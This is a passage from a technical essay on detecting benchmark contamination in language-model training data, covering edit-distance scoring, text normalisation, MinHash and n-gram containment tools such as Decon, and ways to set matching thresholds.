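| | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **t** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **r** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| **a** | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **i** | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| **n** | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The lowest value in the bottom row is 1, under the "n" of "tran". Tracing back from that cell leads to the top row just before the "t", so the best-matching stretch is "tran", one edit away from "train". The ordinary Levenshtein distance between the two full strings is 6.

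It is now natural to divide by the item's own length, m. The edit count d never exceeds m, because deleting the whole item always matches it to an empty stretch of the page, so the score 1 − d/m stays between 0 and 1. "Tran" gets 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. A page that contains variant (a) needs at most 4 edits, so it scores at least 0.95 regardless of its length.

An unrelated long page will still usually score slightly higher than an unrelated text of the item's length, because the method picks the best match from thousands of stretches of the page. A threshold tuned on short questions may therefore flag too many unrelated web pages.

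Sliding windows are a simpler approximation. The program cuts the page into overlapping windows as long as the item, scores each window in the ordinary way and keeps the highest score. A copy rarely begins exactly where a window does, so its score depends on the spacing between windows. If a window starts every 20 characters, an intact copy of the train item is at most 10 characters out of line with the nearest one. That window holds at least 71 of the 81 characters and scores at least 0.88. With a window every 40 characters, the minimum score drops to 0.75. Closer spacing takes more computation. With a window every 20 characters, the program fills about 3.3 million cells for a 10,000-character page, compared with 810,000 in Sellers's table.

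The `partial_ratio` function in RapidFuzz also looks for the best position of the shorter text within the longer one and returns the sum score for that position. It is sure to find the best position only if the shorter text has at most 64 characters. For longer texts, it finds blocks that the two strings share, lines the shorter string up with each block, and keeps the best result. This is much faster but can miss the best alignment. The train item, at 81 characters, is over the limit, and so are most exam questions. An intact copy still scores 100 because the shared block is the whole item, but the function is more likely to miss the best alignment for copies with many scattered edits.

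Some developers avoid the problem by using edit distance only for texts of similar length. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline that compares whole training documents with one another by normalised token-level edit distance, but checks for benchmark items by containment, so that surrounding text does not dilute a match. Ettinger and colleagues describe the Olmo 3 tool, which starts from a single matching n-gram, extends the match in both directions, counts the neighbouring n-grams that also match, and flags the document if the count passes a threshold.

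A benchmark item can also be the longer text. If the train item came with 60 characters of answer options and a website copied only the 81-character question, the longer-text score would be 81/141, or 0.57, even though the question was copied exactly. Ettinger and colleagues, who were cleaning data for the late part of pretraining, matched the question, the answer and any reading passage separately. For multiple-choice items they used the full text of the answer, because a label such as "B" would match almost anything.

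### Characters, words, tokens or syntax trees

The formulas work for any kind of symbol, but the scores depend on the kind. Comparing characters tolerates misspellings and changed endings. If someone mistypes one letter in every word of the train item, at least 64 of the 81 characters stay the same, so the score is at least 0.79 by characters but 0 by words. But unrelated words share letters, which raises the character scores of unrelated texts and narrows the gap between them and real copies. For example, "travels" and "covers" have a longer-text score of 3/7 by characters and 0 by words.

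Comparing texts by words counts each changed word as one edit, whether one letter changed or all of them. Variants (a) and (b) score 0.95 and 0.99 by characters, but both score 16/17, or 0.94, by words. The table is also smaller. For two texts of the item's length, it has 17 × 17 = 289 cells, compared with 6,561 for characters.

Tokens are between characters and words in size. Common words are usually single tokens, and a tokenizer (the program that splits text for a language model) breaks rare words into several. The same edit can therefore count for more or less depending on the tokenizer, so a threshold tuned with one may not suit another. For example, changing the 6 in "60" alters half of the number if the tokenizer splits it into two tokens, but the entire number if the tokenizer keeps it whole.

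Program code has a structure that none of these units captures. Renaming a variable throughout a function changes many characters but not what the function does. A syntax tree represents the code by its grammar, for example as a loop that contains an assignment whose right-hand side is an addition. If the comparison ignores names, the renamed copy has the same tree as the original. *code llm contamination*, the software for Riddell, Ni and Cohan's study of code benchmarks, runs Dolos, a tool for detecting copied source code, to compare programs with the benchmarks' reference solutions. However, unrelated short functions often have similar trees. Many beginners' exercises consist of one loop and one running total, so a structural match between two of them is weak evidence of copying.

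### Cleaning the text first

Filters often clean both texts before comparing them, so that formatting differences do not count as edits. This cleaning can affect the score more than the choice of formula does. If someone retypes the train item in capitals, only the spaces, digits, punctuation marks and the two letters that were already capitals still match. Those make up 23 of the 81 characters, so the score is 0.28. Converting both texts to lower case restores it to 1.

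Since version 3.0.0, RapidFuzz by default no longer converts text to lower case, trims spaces at the ends or removes characters other than letters and digits. Its documentation warns that scores may differ from those of earlier versions, so someone who reruns an old filter with a newer version may get different results from the same threshold.

Removing punctuation and symbols, as Yang and colleagues did for Qwen2, is harmless in most prose but risky in maths. "Solve x + 3 = 7" and "Solve x − 3 = 7" become identical, although their answers are 4 and 10. The changed instance then gets a perfect score, and no threshold can separate it from the item.

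Before looking for shared 13-grams, *MixtureVitae* (2025), a paper on an open pretraining dataset, standardises the character encoding with a scheme named NFKC, converts the text to lower case, splits it into tokens and removes common English words. NFKC replaces unusual forms of a character with the plain one, so full-width digits from a Japanese website match ordinary digits. It also turns a superscript 2 into a normal 2, which makes "5²" the same as "52".

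Removing common words reduces chance matches, including those that inflate the shorter-text score on long pages, but it also shortens the item. Without "a", "in", "what", "is" and "its", the train question has only 11 words left, so a search for shared 13-word runs would miss even a perfect copy. An edit-distance filter has no such minimum, but each remaining word makes up a larger share of the score, and variant (a) falls from 16/17 to 10/11. Some lists of common words also include "not", and deleting it can reverse a question's meaning.

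The same difficulty is worse with formulas, because authors can write one expression in several ways. In LaTeX, the usual notation for typesetting maths, one half is `\frac{1}{2}`, while on a plain web page it is "1/2". The LCS distance between the two is 10, so a problem with a few fractions can score below a threshold even if nobody has changed a word or a number. Deleting LaTeX commands and braces is quick, but it turns one half into "12", the same string as the number twelve. Translating both texts into a single notation avoids this mistake but requires a program that can read the formulas and does not fail on badly formed ones.

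## Searching a large corpus without comparing every pair

The most direct way to run an edit-distance filter is to compare every benchmark item with every training text. Xin's six maths benchmarks have 1,949 test items, and the sixteen post-training collections have 1,673,514 problems, which makes about 3.26 billion pairs. If every text is 300 characters long, each pair needs a table of 90,000 cells, and all the pairs together need about 3 × 10¹⁴. A processor core that fills a billion cells a second would take three and a half days. A hundred cores would take less than an hour, so comparing every pair is practical for post-training data of this size.

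Comparing every pair is not practical for web-scale pretraining data. Finding the stretch of a page that best matches an item means computing one table cell for each pairing of a character in the item with a character in the page, so the total number of cells is the combined length of the items multiplied by the length of the corpus. *Beam Model Technical Report* reports 23.8 trillion tokens of pretraining data, or roughly 95 trillion characters at four characters a token. Searching that much text for Xin's 1,949 items would take about 6 × 10¹⁹ cells, or nearly 1,800 years on the same core. Ten thousand cores could finish in about two months, but those items cover only six maths benchmarks, and the *K2-Horizon* team scanned for 208.

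A better algorithm for computing edit distance is unlikely to help much, because the worst case stays roughly quadratic if the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis holds. The hypothesis is, roughly, that checking whether any choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true can't be done much faster than by trying every choice. Backurs and Indyk proved the link in 2015 by showing that a substantially faster method for edit distance would also speed up this check. Faster methods are still possible when two texts are close, and a program can still skip pairs altogether.

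### Skipping pairs without losing matches

Search programs often run a fast test on all pairs and compute the full score only for those that pass. Lankes, Kocher and colleagues (2026), in *Joining Large String Collections with Jaro-Winkler Similarity*, call this filter-and-verify. They apply it to a similarity measure designed for matching names in US Census records, but it also works for edit distance. Some of the fast tests are exact, meaning they reject only pairs whose full score would fail the threshold.

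The simplest exact test is the comparison of lengths described earlier. With a longer-text score of at least 0.75, only texts of 61 to 108 characters can match the 81-character train item. With the sum score, the range is 49 to 135. A program that sorts the training texts by length can skip everything outside the range. The test works well for separate questions but not for items inside long pages.

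Another test counts shared characters and ignores their order. "Travels" and "covers" share four letters, so their longest common subsequence can have at most four, though it actually has three. Lankes and colleagues use a similar test, and their full method is up to a thousand times faster than earlier ones on collections of up to a million strings. The test is less useful for paragraphs, because most long English texts contain similar proportions of each letter.

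A stronger test uses the pigeonhole principle to find every text within k edits of an item. The program cuts the item into k + 1 pieces. Each edit can change at most one piece, so any text within k edits must contain at least one piece intact. The program can then look for exact copies of the pieces, which is fast, and compare the full texts only where it finds one.

For the train item, a Levenshtein similarity of 0.95 allows four edits to a text of the same length, so the program cuts the item into five pieces of 16 or 17 characters. Variant (a), with "covers" for "travels", changes only the first piece, and the other four are rare enough to make good search terms. But a similarity of 0.75 allows 20 edits, which means 21 pieces of three or four characters, and almost every English page contains some of those. Longer items allow proportionally more edits, so the pieces stay about 1/(1 − t)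 symbols long, where t is the threshold. Comparing words instead of characters helps, because a piece of four words is much rarer than a piece of four letters.

Shared n-grams give a similar test. An item of m symbols contains m − q + 1 runs of length q, and one edit can destroy at most q of them. After k edits, at least

m − q + 1 − kq

of the runs survive. The train item has 17 words and therefore 15 runs of three words. A training text within four word edits must share at least 15 − 12 = 3 of them, so the program can reject any text that shares fewer. For runs of 13 words the formula gives 5 − 13 after a single edit, which is negative and guarantees nothing. A search for shared 13-grams is therefore not an exact test for an item this short.

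If the score is a true metric, the triangle inequality can rule out further pairs. For example, if a benchmark item is 60 edits from some reference text and a training text is 90 edits from the same reference, the item and the training text must be at least 30 edits apart. A filter with a limit of 20 can therefore skip the pair. This usually rules out few pairs, because unrelated texts of similar length are mostly about equally far from any reference.

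### Making each comparison cheaper

For the remaining pairs, the program rarely needs to calculate the whole table. Ukkonen showed in 1985 that a limit of k edits confines the calculation to a band around the diagonal. If two texts have the same length, an alignment that strays s cells from the diagonal needs s insertions or deletions to get there and s more to return, so it can stray at most k/2 cells. For two 300-character texts and a limit of 15 edits, the band has about 4,400 of the 90,000 cells. With a limit of 75, which corresponds to a similarity of 0.75, it has about 21,000. The program can also stop as soon as every value in a row exceeds the limit, because the final distance can't be smaller than the lowest value in any row.

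In 1999, Myers found a different way to speed up the calculation. Neighbouring cells in a row never differ by more than 1, so a program can store each difference in two bits, one marking a rise and the other a fall. It can then update 64 cells at once with a few ordinary processor instructions. A 300-character row takes five such steps, so the whole table takes 1,500 steps instead of 90,000. This cuts the time for Xin's 3.26 billion comparisons on one core from days to hours.

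Both methods return the exact distance, and removing shared beginnings and endings first doesn't change it. But all three only make each comparison faster, and a web corpus has too many pairs to compare them all.

### MinHash

MinHash finds similar documents without comparing every pair, but it can miss some. It estimates the Jaccard index, which is the number of n-grams two documents share divided by the number that occur in either.

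1. A hash function gives every n-gram a number that looks random but is always the same for the same n-gram.
2. The program keeps only the smallest number in each document.
3. Among all the n-grams in two documents, each is equally likely to have the smallest number. The two documents therefore have the same minimum exactly when that n-gram is one they share, and the probability of this is their Jaccard index.
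4. The program repeats this with many hash functions, so that each document has a list of minimums, called its signature.

Locality-sensitive hashing then groups the documents. The program splits each signature into r bands of b numbers and puts documents with an identical band in the same bucket. Two documents become a candidate pair if they share at least one bucket. If their Jaccard index is s, they agree on a given band with probability s^b, so the chance that they become candidates is

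1 − (1 − s^b)^r.

This rises steeply from near 0 to near 1 as s increases, and developers choose b and r to put the steep part close to the similarity threshold they want.

Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, used MinHash to find candidate pairs in pretraining datasets and edit distance to check them. Their MinHash search used 5-grams and 450 bands of 20 hash values. They then computed the true Jaccard index of each candidate pair. If it was above 0.8, they computed the Levenshtein similarity, which also had to be above 0.8 for the pair to count as near-duplicates. In C4, a collection of 360 million web documents, 4.6% of the validation documents had a near-duplicate in the training set.

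In *Zyda*, a paper on a pretraining dataset of 1.3 trillion tokens, Tokpanov, Millidge and colleagues (2024) used edit similarity to audit MinHash matches instead of filtering them. They sampled 4.8 million pairs that MinHash had marked as duplicates at a Jaccard threshold of 40%. By edit similarity, 3.1% were false positives, fewer than the 5.4% they expected from theory. This kind of audit can't show how many duplicates MinHash missed, because it only covers pairs that MinHash found.

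They do give theoretical false-negative rates of 3.4% for the 40% threshold and 3.3% for a stricter 80% threshold. These rates closely match the area under the curve of missed pairs, taken over the whole range of Jaccard values from 0 to 1, so the share of true duplicates lost can be much higher. At the 80% threshold, about 17% of duplicates would be missed if they were spread evenly between 0.8 and 1. The formula gives the following chances that a pair becomes a candidate, with the settings Ettinger and colleagues used to deduplicate the Olmo 3 web data included for comparison.

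| Jaccard index | Lee and colleagues (450 bands of 20) | Ettinger and colleagues (26 bands of 11) | Tokpanov and colleagues, 80% setting (9 bands of 13) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.04% | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| 0.6 | 1.6% | 9% | 1.2% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 41% | 8% |
| 0.8 | 99.5% | 90% | 40% |
| 0.9 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 93% |

A high edit similarity does not guarantee a high Jaccard index, especially for short texts. The train item has 13 runs of five words, and variant (a) changes three of them. The two texts therefore share 10 of 16 distinct runs, for a Jaccard index of 0.63, although 16 of their 17 words are the same. With Lee and colleagues' settings, the pair would have about a 4% chance of becoming a candidate, and the exact Jaccard check would reject it even if it did. They designed those settings for web documents, where one changed word lowers the index much less. In a document of 486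 tokens, the average for C4, it leaves a Jaccard index of about 0.98.

### Two rules in one pipeline

The Beam report, from November 2026, describes a similar sequence for removing duplicate documents from pretraining data. The program first removes exact copies by comparing content hashes, then uses MinHash to group documents that share many token n-grams. Finally, it computes a token-level edit distance for each candidate pair and, if the two documents are similar enough, deletes the one ranked lower for source and quality. This last step is meant to improve precision, because edit distance accounts for the order of n-grams, which MinHash ignores.

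Even there, computing the edit distance was sometimes too slow, so the team removed some very long documents and some documents in highly repetitive groups by rank, without the full check. They accepted some false positives to keep the pipeline fast enough to run regularly as new data came in. This is reasonable for duplicate web pages, since another copy of the text usually remains.

The same team used containment rather than edit distance to find benchmark items. They deleted a training document if it contained at least 30% of an item's distinct 13-token runs, a rule they chose after testing its precision and recall. They used a different rule here because a benchmark item may take up only a few lines of a long page, so both MinHash and whole-text edit distance can miss it. If a 2,000-word page quotes the train item in full, their Jaccard index on five-word runs is at most 13/1,996, or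 0.7%, so MinHash would almost never pair them, but the containment is 100%.

A copy of a long item can contain more edits than a copy of a short one before its containment falls below the cut-off. An item of 300 tokens has 288 runs of 13, and a document must contain 87 of them to reach the cut-off. Since each changed token breaks at most 13 runs, a copy with 15 changed tokens will always reach it. If we count words as tokens, the train item has only five runs, and all five include the words from "miles" to "speed". Replacing "average" with "mean" therefore breaks all five and reduces the containment from 100% to zero.

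### Decon

Decon, the tool Ettinger and colleagues built for Olmo 3, also searches for n-grams but scores the matches in more detail. They ran it on data for the late stages of pretraining, not on the main web mix, because studies had found that models memorise most strongly near the end of training.

Decon builds an inverted index that lists, for each n-gram, the benchmark items that contain it. Benchmarks are tiny compared with the corpus, so the index fits in memory, and Decon reads through the corpus once, looking up n-grams as it goes. Most lookups find nothing, which saves time, and Decon saves more by checking n-grams only at regular intervals. If it checks a 5-gram at every fifth token, any intact run of nine tokens will still contain a 5-gram that it checks.

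When a lookup succeeds, the program extends the match in both directions. It drops an item only after 11 misses, so a few edits don't end the search. It never starts a match from very common n-grams because they rarely lead to a real copy.

The program then calculates what share of the item's n-grams it found, giving rare ones more weight. A run such as "which of the following is" is weak evidence of copying because it occurs in a great many exam questions, while a run with an unusual name or number is much stronger evidence. Decon then combines the scores for question, answer and passage. If there is no passage, the question has a weight of 0.75 and the answer 0.25. For short questions, it moves some of the weight from the question to the other parts. It also lowers the scores of short texts unless the match is perfect, because a short overlap is more likely to be a coincidence.

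Decon relies on overlapping n-grams to preserve word order, and never compares two strings or computes an edit distance. Ettinger and colleagues say that unrelated texts could in principle share enough n-grams to produce a false match, but that they have not seen this happen.

The n-gram length and threshold strongly affect which near-copies a search finds. Ai2's *Fast contamination detection for ML training data*, the page for Decon's Python package, lists 5-grams and a threshold of 0.8. The K2-Horizon team required longer and closer matches, using 8-grams for questions and a threshold of 0.85. The following table gives the share of the train item's n-grams that each variant keeps, again counting words as tokens and omitting Decon's weights and length adjustment.

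| Variant | 13-grams (Beam, cut-off 30%) | 5-grams (Decon package, 80%) | 8-grams (K2-Horizon, 85%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) "covers" for "travels" | 40% | 77% | 70% |
| (b) "80" for "60" | 20% | 69% | 60% |
| (c) request added in front | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| (d) reworded | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Every rule flags (c) and misses (d). Only the Beam rule flags (a), partly by luck, because the changed word is near the beginning. Decon can therefore miss a near-copy of a short question when only one word differs, although an edit-distance filter on whole words would give the same pair a score of 0.94.

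In the K2-Horizon pretraining data, Decon found 197,149 matches in the 88,625 documents the team removed, and about 172,000 of them scored 0.95 or higher. Of the 37 datasets with any match, 35 had matches in at most 0.01% of their documents. The team found no matches for GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, or for the 2025 problems from AIME, an American maths competition. *FLUX* (2026), which describes another pretraining corpus, reports 243 contaminated documents out of about 62 million, or 0.0004%, after a Decon scan for nine benchmarks.

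These rates are low partly because contamination is rare and partly because the filters are strict. The large share of near-perfect scores in the K2-Horizon data could mean that most leaked items are intact, or that edited copies mostly scored below 0.85, where the team did not count them.

### Copies lost in the first stage

A pair that the first stage rejects never gets an edit-distance score, so no threshold can recover it. Suppose the first stage passes 70% of the copies in a corpus. With a threshold of 0.9, the edit-distance check might keep 80% of those, for a total recall of 56%. Lowering the threshold to zero would keep every candidate but raise recall only to 70%. Developers who keep lowering the threshold until they find no more copies may wrongly conclude that none are left, when the first stage has rejected the other 30%.

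*MeditronFO* (2026), which concerns language models for medicine, describes a pipeline where this could easily happen. A training sample becomes a candidate if it shares any 8-gram with a benchmark question. The pipeline then aligns the two texts token by token and removes the sample if the normalised difference is at most 0.5. That is a generous limit, which would allow about eight of the train item's 17 words to change. But consider this copy:

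> A train travels 60 miles over 2 hours. What is its mean speed in miles per hour?

The copy differs from the item in only two words, for a difference of 2/17, or 0.12. But because these are the sixth and twelfth words, the longest shared run is five words, and the copy never reaches the alignment step. For an item of this length, the first stage is certain to pass a copy only if at most one word has changed. Shortening the n-grams to five words would make this copy a candidate, but raising the limit of 0.5 would not.

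The same problem affects recall measurements. Xin's search combined text matching with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. It reduced the 3.26 billion possible pairs to 21,796 candidates. The best policy found 98% of the confirmed leaks in the held-back collections, but if the search had returned only 80% of the real leaks, the policy's true recall would be about 79%. Embeddings can find reworded copies that share no long n-gram with the item, so this search probably missed fewer leaks than an n-gram search would have.

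For post-training data, developers can check the first stage directly by comparing a random sample of training texts with every item. For 10,000 texts of 300 characters and Xin's 1,949 items, this would take about half an hour on one core without shortcuts. However, such a sample would contain very few copies. Xin's best policy removed 0.08% of the training problems, or about eight in 10,000. Developers can add edited copies of benchmark items to the sample so that there are more to count, but the result then depends on whether those edits resemble the ones that people and models make.

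## Setting the threshold

Each candidate pair that reaches the full comparison gets a similarity score, and the developer has to decide how high the score must be for the pair to count as a copy. Published cut-offs vary widely. Guha and colleagues require a similarity of at least 0.75, measured in characters, while the pipeline in *MeditronFO* allows a difference of up to 0.5, measured in tokens. A developer can't infer from either number what cut-off to use elsewhere.

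A developer can get better guidance from labelled examples, the scores of unrelated texts, the effect of leaked items on a model's results, and the relative harm of missed copies and false matches.

### Testing the filter on labelled questions

The most direct method is to collect texts whose status is known, run the filter at several thresholds and count the mistakes. Guha and colleagues did this for their post-training data. They took questions from MATH500 (competition maths), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and LiveCodeBench (programming). They kept some of the questions exactly as they were and altered others in three ways:

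- They embedded the question in a longer context, for example by adding a request for help in front of it, as in variant (c).
- They replaced several words with synonyms, numerical expressions with equivalent ones, and variable names with other names.
- They changed the paragraph breaks, the order of the sentences and the punctuation.

This gave them 3,092 contaminated questions. They wrote 3,000 original questions by hand for the clean half of the test bed. They then tuned the filter to miss almost no copies without discarding many clean questions. The final version, with a 75% threshold and a 13-gram rule, missed 12 of the 3,092 copies (99.6% recall) and discarded about 42 of the clean questions (1.4%). Lowering the similarity threshold or shortening the n-grams raised the false-positive rate significantly.

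With samples this large, chance has little effect on the two rates, much less than the choice of questions does. The share of missed copies could plausibly be between 0.2% and 0.7%, and the share of discarded clean questions between 1% and 1.9%.

Both rates measure the two rules combined, so they are weak evidence about the 75% threshold. If a question has at least 13 tokens, an exact copy shares a 13-gram with it, and so does a copy with a request in front. Reordering whole sentences also leaves long runs of tokens intact. Only the reworded questions seriously test the edit-distance rule. If the exact copies and the three altered groups had 773 questions each, and all 12 misses were reworded questions, recall on that group would be 98.4%. Even then, the 13-gram rule alone might have caught some of the other 761.

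The train item gives an idea of how much rewording the threshold tolerates:

> A locomotive covers 60 miles in 2 hours. What is its mean velocity in miles per hour?

This copy replaces four of the 17 words and shares no 13-gram with the item, so only the similarity rule can catch it. Its longer-text score is about 0.76. If "in 2 hours" is also changed to "over 2 hours", the score drops to about 0.72 and the filter misses the copy.

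The clean questions were also easy to tell apart from the test items because people had written them from scratch. Real training collections contain problems from the same competitions and textbooks as the benchmarks, often built on the same templates. Such problems can score very high. For example, variant (b), which replaces 60 miles with 80, scores 0.99. The false-positive rate on a real maths collection is therefore probably higher than 1.4% for a developer who wants to keep changed instances.

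The team measured the filter's error rates on the same questions they had used to tune it. Error rates measured this way tend to be too low, because tuning partly fits the filter to the quirks of the sample. The team could have avoided this by setting aside some questions for the final measurement.

### The scores of unrelated texts

A threshold also has to be higher than the scores that unrelated texts reach by chance. Those scores are higher than one might expect, because the longest common subsequence is the longest match among an enormous number of ways to line up two texts.

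Take two long random strings of zeros and ones. Compared position by position, they agree half the time. A simple procedure finds a longer common subsequence:

1. Compare the next unread symbol in each string. If they are the same, keep them and move on in both strings.
2. If they differ, discard the symbol in one string and read on there until the symbol waiting in the other string turns up. Keep that match.
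3. At the next mismatch, read ahead in the other string instead, so that both get used up at the same rate.

Half of the matches come immediately and use two symbols, one from each string. The other half use four on average: the discarded symbol, two more to reach a match, and the matching symbol from the other string. The overall average is three symbols per match, or one and a half from each string, so the common subsequence is two thirds as long as the strings. With k equally likely symbols, the same procedure gives 2/(k + 1) of the length.

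The longest common subsequence of two random strings is longer still. As strings of k equally likely symbols grow, its average length approaches a fixed fraction of the string length, called the Chvátal–Sankoff constant for k. Václav Chvátal and David Sankoff began studying these fractions in the 1970s, partly to help researchers judge whether a common subsequence in real data was longer than expected by chance. The constant is at least 0.788 for two symbols, 0.599 for four and 0.386 for ten. For large alphabets it is close to 2/√k, so even with a hundred symbols, the strings have a common subsequence nearly a fifth of their length, although only 1% of positions match.

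Two characters picked at random from English text, counting spaces, match about 7 or 8% of the time, as they would in an alphabet of 13 equally likely symbols. The comparison is rough because English characters are not equally likely, but it suggests that two unrelated English texts of the same length should score between 0.4 and 0.5 when compared by characters. Unrelated texts score lower when compared by words or tokens, which is one reason the 0.5 cut-off that *MeditronFO* applies to tokens is less lax than it would be for characters.

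The average is only a starting point, since a filter compares each item with every training text and the highest chance score is the one that causes a false positive. For random strings it is possible to put a limit on that score. Changing one symbol in either string changes the length of the longest common subsequence by at most 1. McDiarmid's inequality, a standard result in probability, applies to any quantity with this property. For two random strings of n symbols, the probability that the score exceeds the Chvátal–Sankoff constant by δ or more is at most

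e^(−δ²n).

Among N pairs, the expected number of scores that high is at most N times this. It falls to 1 when

δ = √(ln N / n).

The table below adds this margin to an average of 0.45. The last column uses the 3.26 billion pairs from comparing Xin's maths collections with six benchmarks.

| Length in characters | Threshold for one pair (at most a 1% chance of a false match) | Threshold for 3.26 billion pairs (at most one false match expected) |
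|---|---|---|
| 81 | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| 300 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| 1,000 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

These thresholds are higher than they need to be for random text, because the inequality is crude. But they show why one threshold does not suit all items. A text of 1,000 characters is very unlikely to score 0.75 by chance, but the formula does not establish this for a text of 81 characters. At the threshold of 0.97 for the shortest texts, a filter would still flag variant (b) but miss variant (a), which scores 0.95.

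Exam questions share instructions and stock phrases, so unrelated pairs score higher than random strings would. Measuring those scores is therefore better than calculating them. A developer can compare the benchmark with texts that cannot contain copies of it, note the highest score for each item, and set the threshold above that. Texts older than the benchmark items are suitable. For example, Xin's benchmarks include the 30 problems of the 2026 AIME, which came out after most of the training collections were built.

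The highest score among unrelated texts rises with the number of comparisons, so a threshold based on a small sample should be raised somewhat. By the formula above, going from a million pairs to a billion increases the highest score's margin over the average by about a fifth. A more basic limit is that this method only accounts for chance resemblance. A changed instance resembles the item for a reason, so it can score far above any chance level. Nor can the scores of unrelated texts be used to estimate how many real copies a threshold would miss.

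### A rule that depends on length

When the developers of *Hubble* searched their pretraining corpus for the passages they were going to plant, they used a stricter matching rule for short passages than for long ones. The rule for passages longer than 10 tokens was as follows:

- If the passage had at most 40 tokens, a training document had to contain all of it, word for word.
- If it had n tokens and n was more than 40, a document had to contain an unbroken run of n/2 tokens from it. The team tested runs that started n/4 tokens apart.

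A passage of 100 tokens, for instance, has three such runs, which cover tokens 1 to 50, 26 to 75 and 51 to 100. Changing one token always leaves at least one run intact, but changing two, such as tokens 30 and 80, can break all three. The rule can therefore match a copy that is missing much of the text but fail to match a complete copy with a few scattered edits.

The requirement also drops suddenly as passages get longer. A 40-token passage must match in full, but a 44-token passage needs a run of only 22 matching tokens. This is defensible because 22 consecutive tokens are unlikely to match by accident. Half of a 12-token passage would be only six tokens, and a run of six common words appears in many unrelated documents.

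The search removed 7,540 documents, less than 0.002% of the corpus, and the team found few false matches when they checked the results by hand. They did not measure how many altered copies the search missed.

An edit-distance filter can follow the same principle by lowering its threshold as items get longer. The table above suggests roughly how the threshold should fall, but not its exact values. A developer might set it at 0.95 for items under 100 characters and 0.75 for items over 300, then check both figures against labelled pairs.

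### Thresholds based on a model's results

Because contamination can raise scores, another approach is to look for the threshold that best separates the items on which a model has an advantage from the rest. In *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024) developed such a method for pretraining data, the Contamination Threshold Analysis Method (ConTAM).

One method scores each benchmark item for its overlap with the pretraining corpus, then flags items that score above a threshold and treats the rest as clean. The estimated performance gain is the model's result on the whole benchmark minus its result on the clean part. If the threshold is too high, real copies stay in the clean part and the gain shrinks. The gain also shrinks if the threshold is too low, because the flagged part then includes many items that merely share a phrase with the corpus, such as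 "a mosaic with chips of".

A small clean part gives a noisy result, so Singh and colleagues do not simply choose the threshold with the largest gain. They divide the gain by its standard error and choose the threshold with the largest quotient:

z = gain / (σ / √N),

where σ is the standard deviation of the model's results on single items and N is the number of clean items. Suppose a model gets 60% on a benchmark of 1,000 questions, which makes σ about 0.49.

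| Threshold | Clean items | Result on clean items | Gain | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 700 | 55% | 5 points | 2.7 |
| Lower | 400 | 54% | 6 points | 2.4 |

ConTAM would choose the higher threshold here, although the lower one has the larger gain, because the evidence for the gain is stronger.

The study covered 13 benchmarks and seven models from two families, Llama 1 and Pythia. The overlap score that worked most consistently was the share of an item's tokens that fall in its longest single match with the corpus. These are the best thresholds on that score for the Llama 1 models, which have 7 to 65 billion parameters.

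| Benchmark | Best thresholds across the Llama 1 models |
|---|---|
| Big Bench Hard (mixed reasoning tasks) | 0.05–0.06 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 0.08 |
| MMLU | 0.08–0.09 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 0.10–0.11 |
| GSM8K | 0.10–0.12 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 0.13–0.23 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 0.18–0.22 |

The numbers do not carry over to edit distance, since a score of 0.10 here means that one continuous match covers a tenth of the item. The variation in the best thresholds is more useful. Across the whole study, their standard deviation was about 0.02 within a benchmark and 0.1 between benchmarks. A developer who can run only a few calibrations should therefore prioritize covering different benchmarks over different models.

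The right threshold also depends on the model. On GSM8K, MBPP and MATH, the Pythia models showed no significant gain at any threshold, even though their corpus contained matching text. The larger Llama models also seemed to benefit from weaker matches than the smaller ones did. One GSM8K question is about building "57 cars and 73 motorcycles", and the closest match in the corpus was a fragment with 84 cars and 73 motorcycles. The two larger models answered it correctly and the two smaller ones did not. This is one question, so the result may be a coincidence, but the fragment could well come from an altered version of the same problem.

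ConTAM works with any score that ranks the items, so a developer could use each item's highest edit similarity to any training text. The effect of doing so is unclear. When Singh and colleagues allowed up to five mismatched tokens in a match, the order of the items hardly changed, and the rank correlations with the stricter version were all about 0.98 or higher. However, they allowed only substitutions and suggest that a better method would also allow insertions and deletions, as edit distance does.

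The method's main weakness is that it relies on a correlation. Easy questions often have common wording, so they match more of the corpus, and a model would do well on them without any leak. A search over many scores and thresholds may then select the pair that best finds easy questions. The method also fails when a threshold flags nearly all of a benchmark or almost none of it, because one part is then too small to compare. It also needs a trained model, so it comes too late for a developer who wants to clean the data before training. The developer could use an earlier, smaller model instead, but the Llama results suggest that its threshold might be too high for the larger one.

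Retraining avoids the problem of easy questions. In an experiment described in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026), researchers started with DCLM, a web corpus of 630 million documents, and removed every document that shared a 13-gram with any of 12 benchmarks (0.13% of the total). They then selected training data from the rest by the same rules as before and trained a 1.34-billion-parameter model from scratch. One rule's advantage over random selection was 4.13 points before the removal and 3.40 points after, and the ranking of the rules did not change.

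The drop of 0.73 points is an estimate of how much the matching documents contributed to that advantage, but it also includes the effect of losing useful text that the 13-gram rule removed by mistake, and random variation between training runs. It tests only one rule, and finding the best threshold this way would require a new training run for each candidate. The same audit also used a check that takes less compute, repeating the search for matches under several published definitions of contamination, including one that requires 80% overlap. If a conclusion holds under all of them, the exact threshold matters less.

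### Weighing the two errors

Even with perfect knowledge of how many mistakes each threshold makes, a developer would still have to decide which mistakes are worse. Suppose that leaving a copy in the training data does r times as much harm as losing a clean text, and that a given text has probability p of being a copy. Keeping it has an expected cost of p × r, and removing it has an expected cost of 1 − p. Removal is therefore the better choice when

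p > 1 / (1 + r).

If wrongly removing a text is as bad as missing a copy, the filter should remove texts that are more likely than not to be copies. If missing a copy is 19 times as bad, the filter should remove any text with more than a 5% chance of being one.

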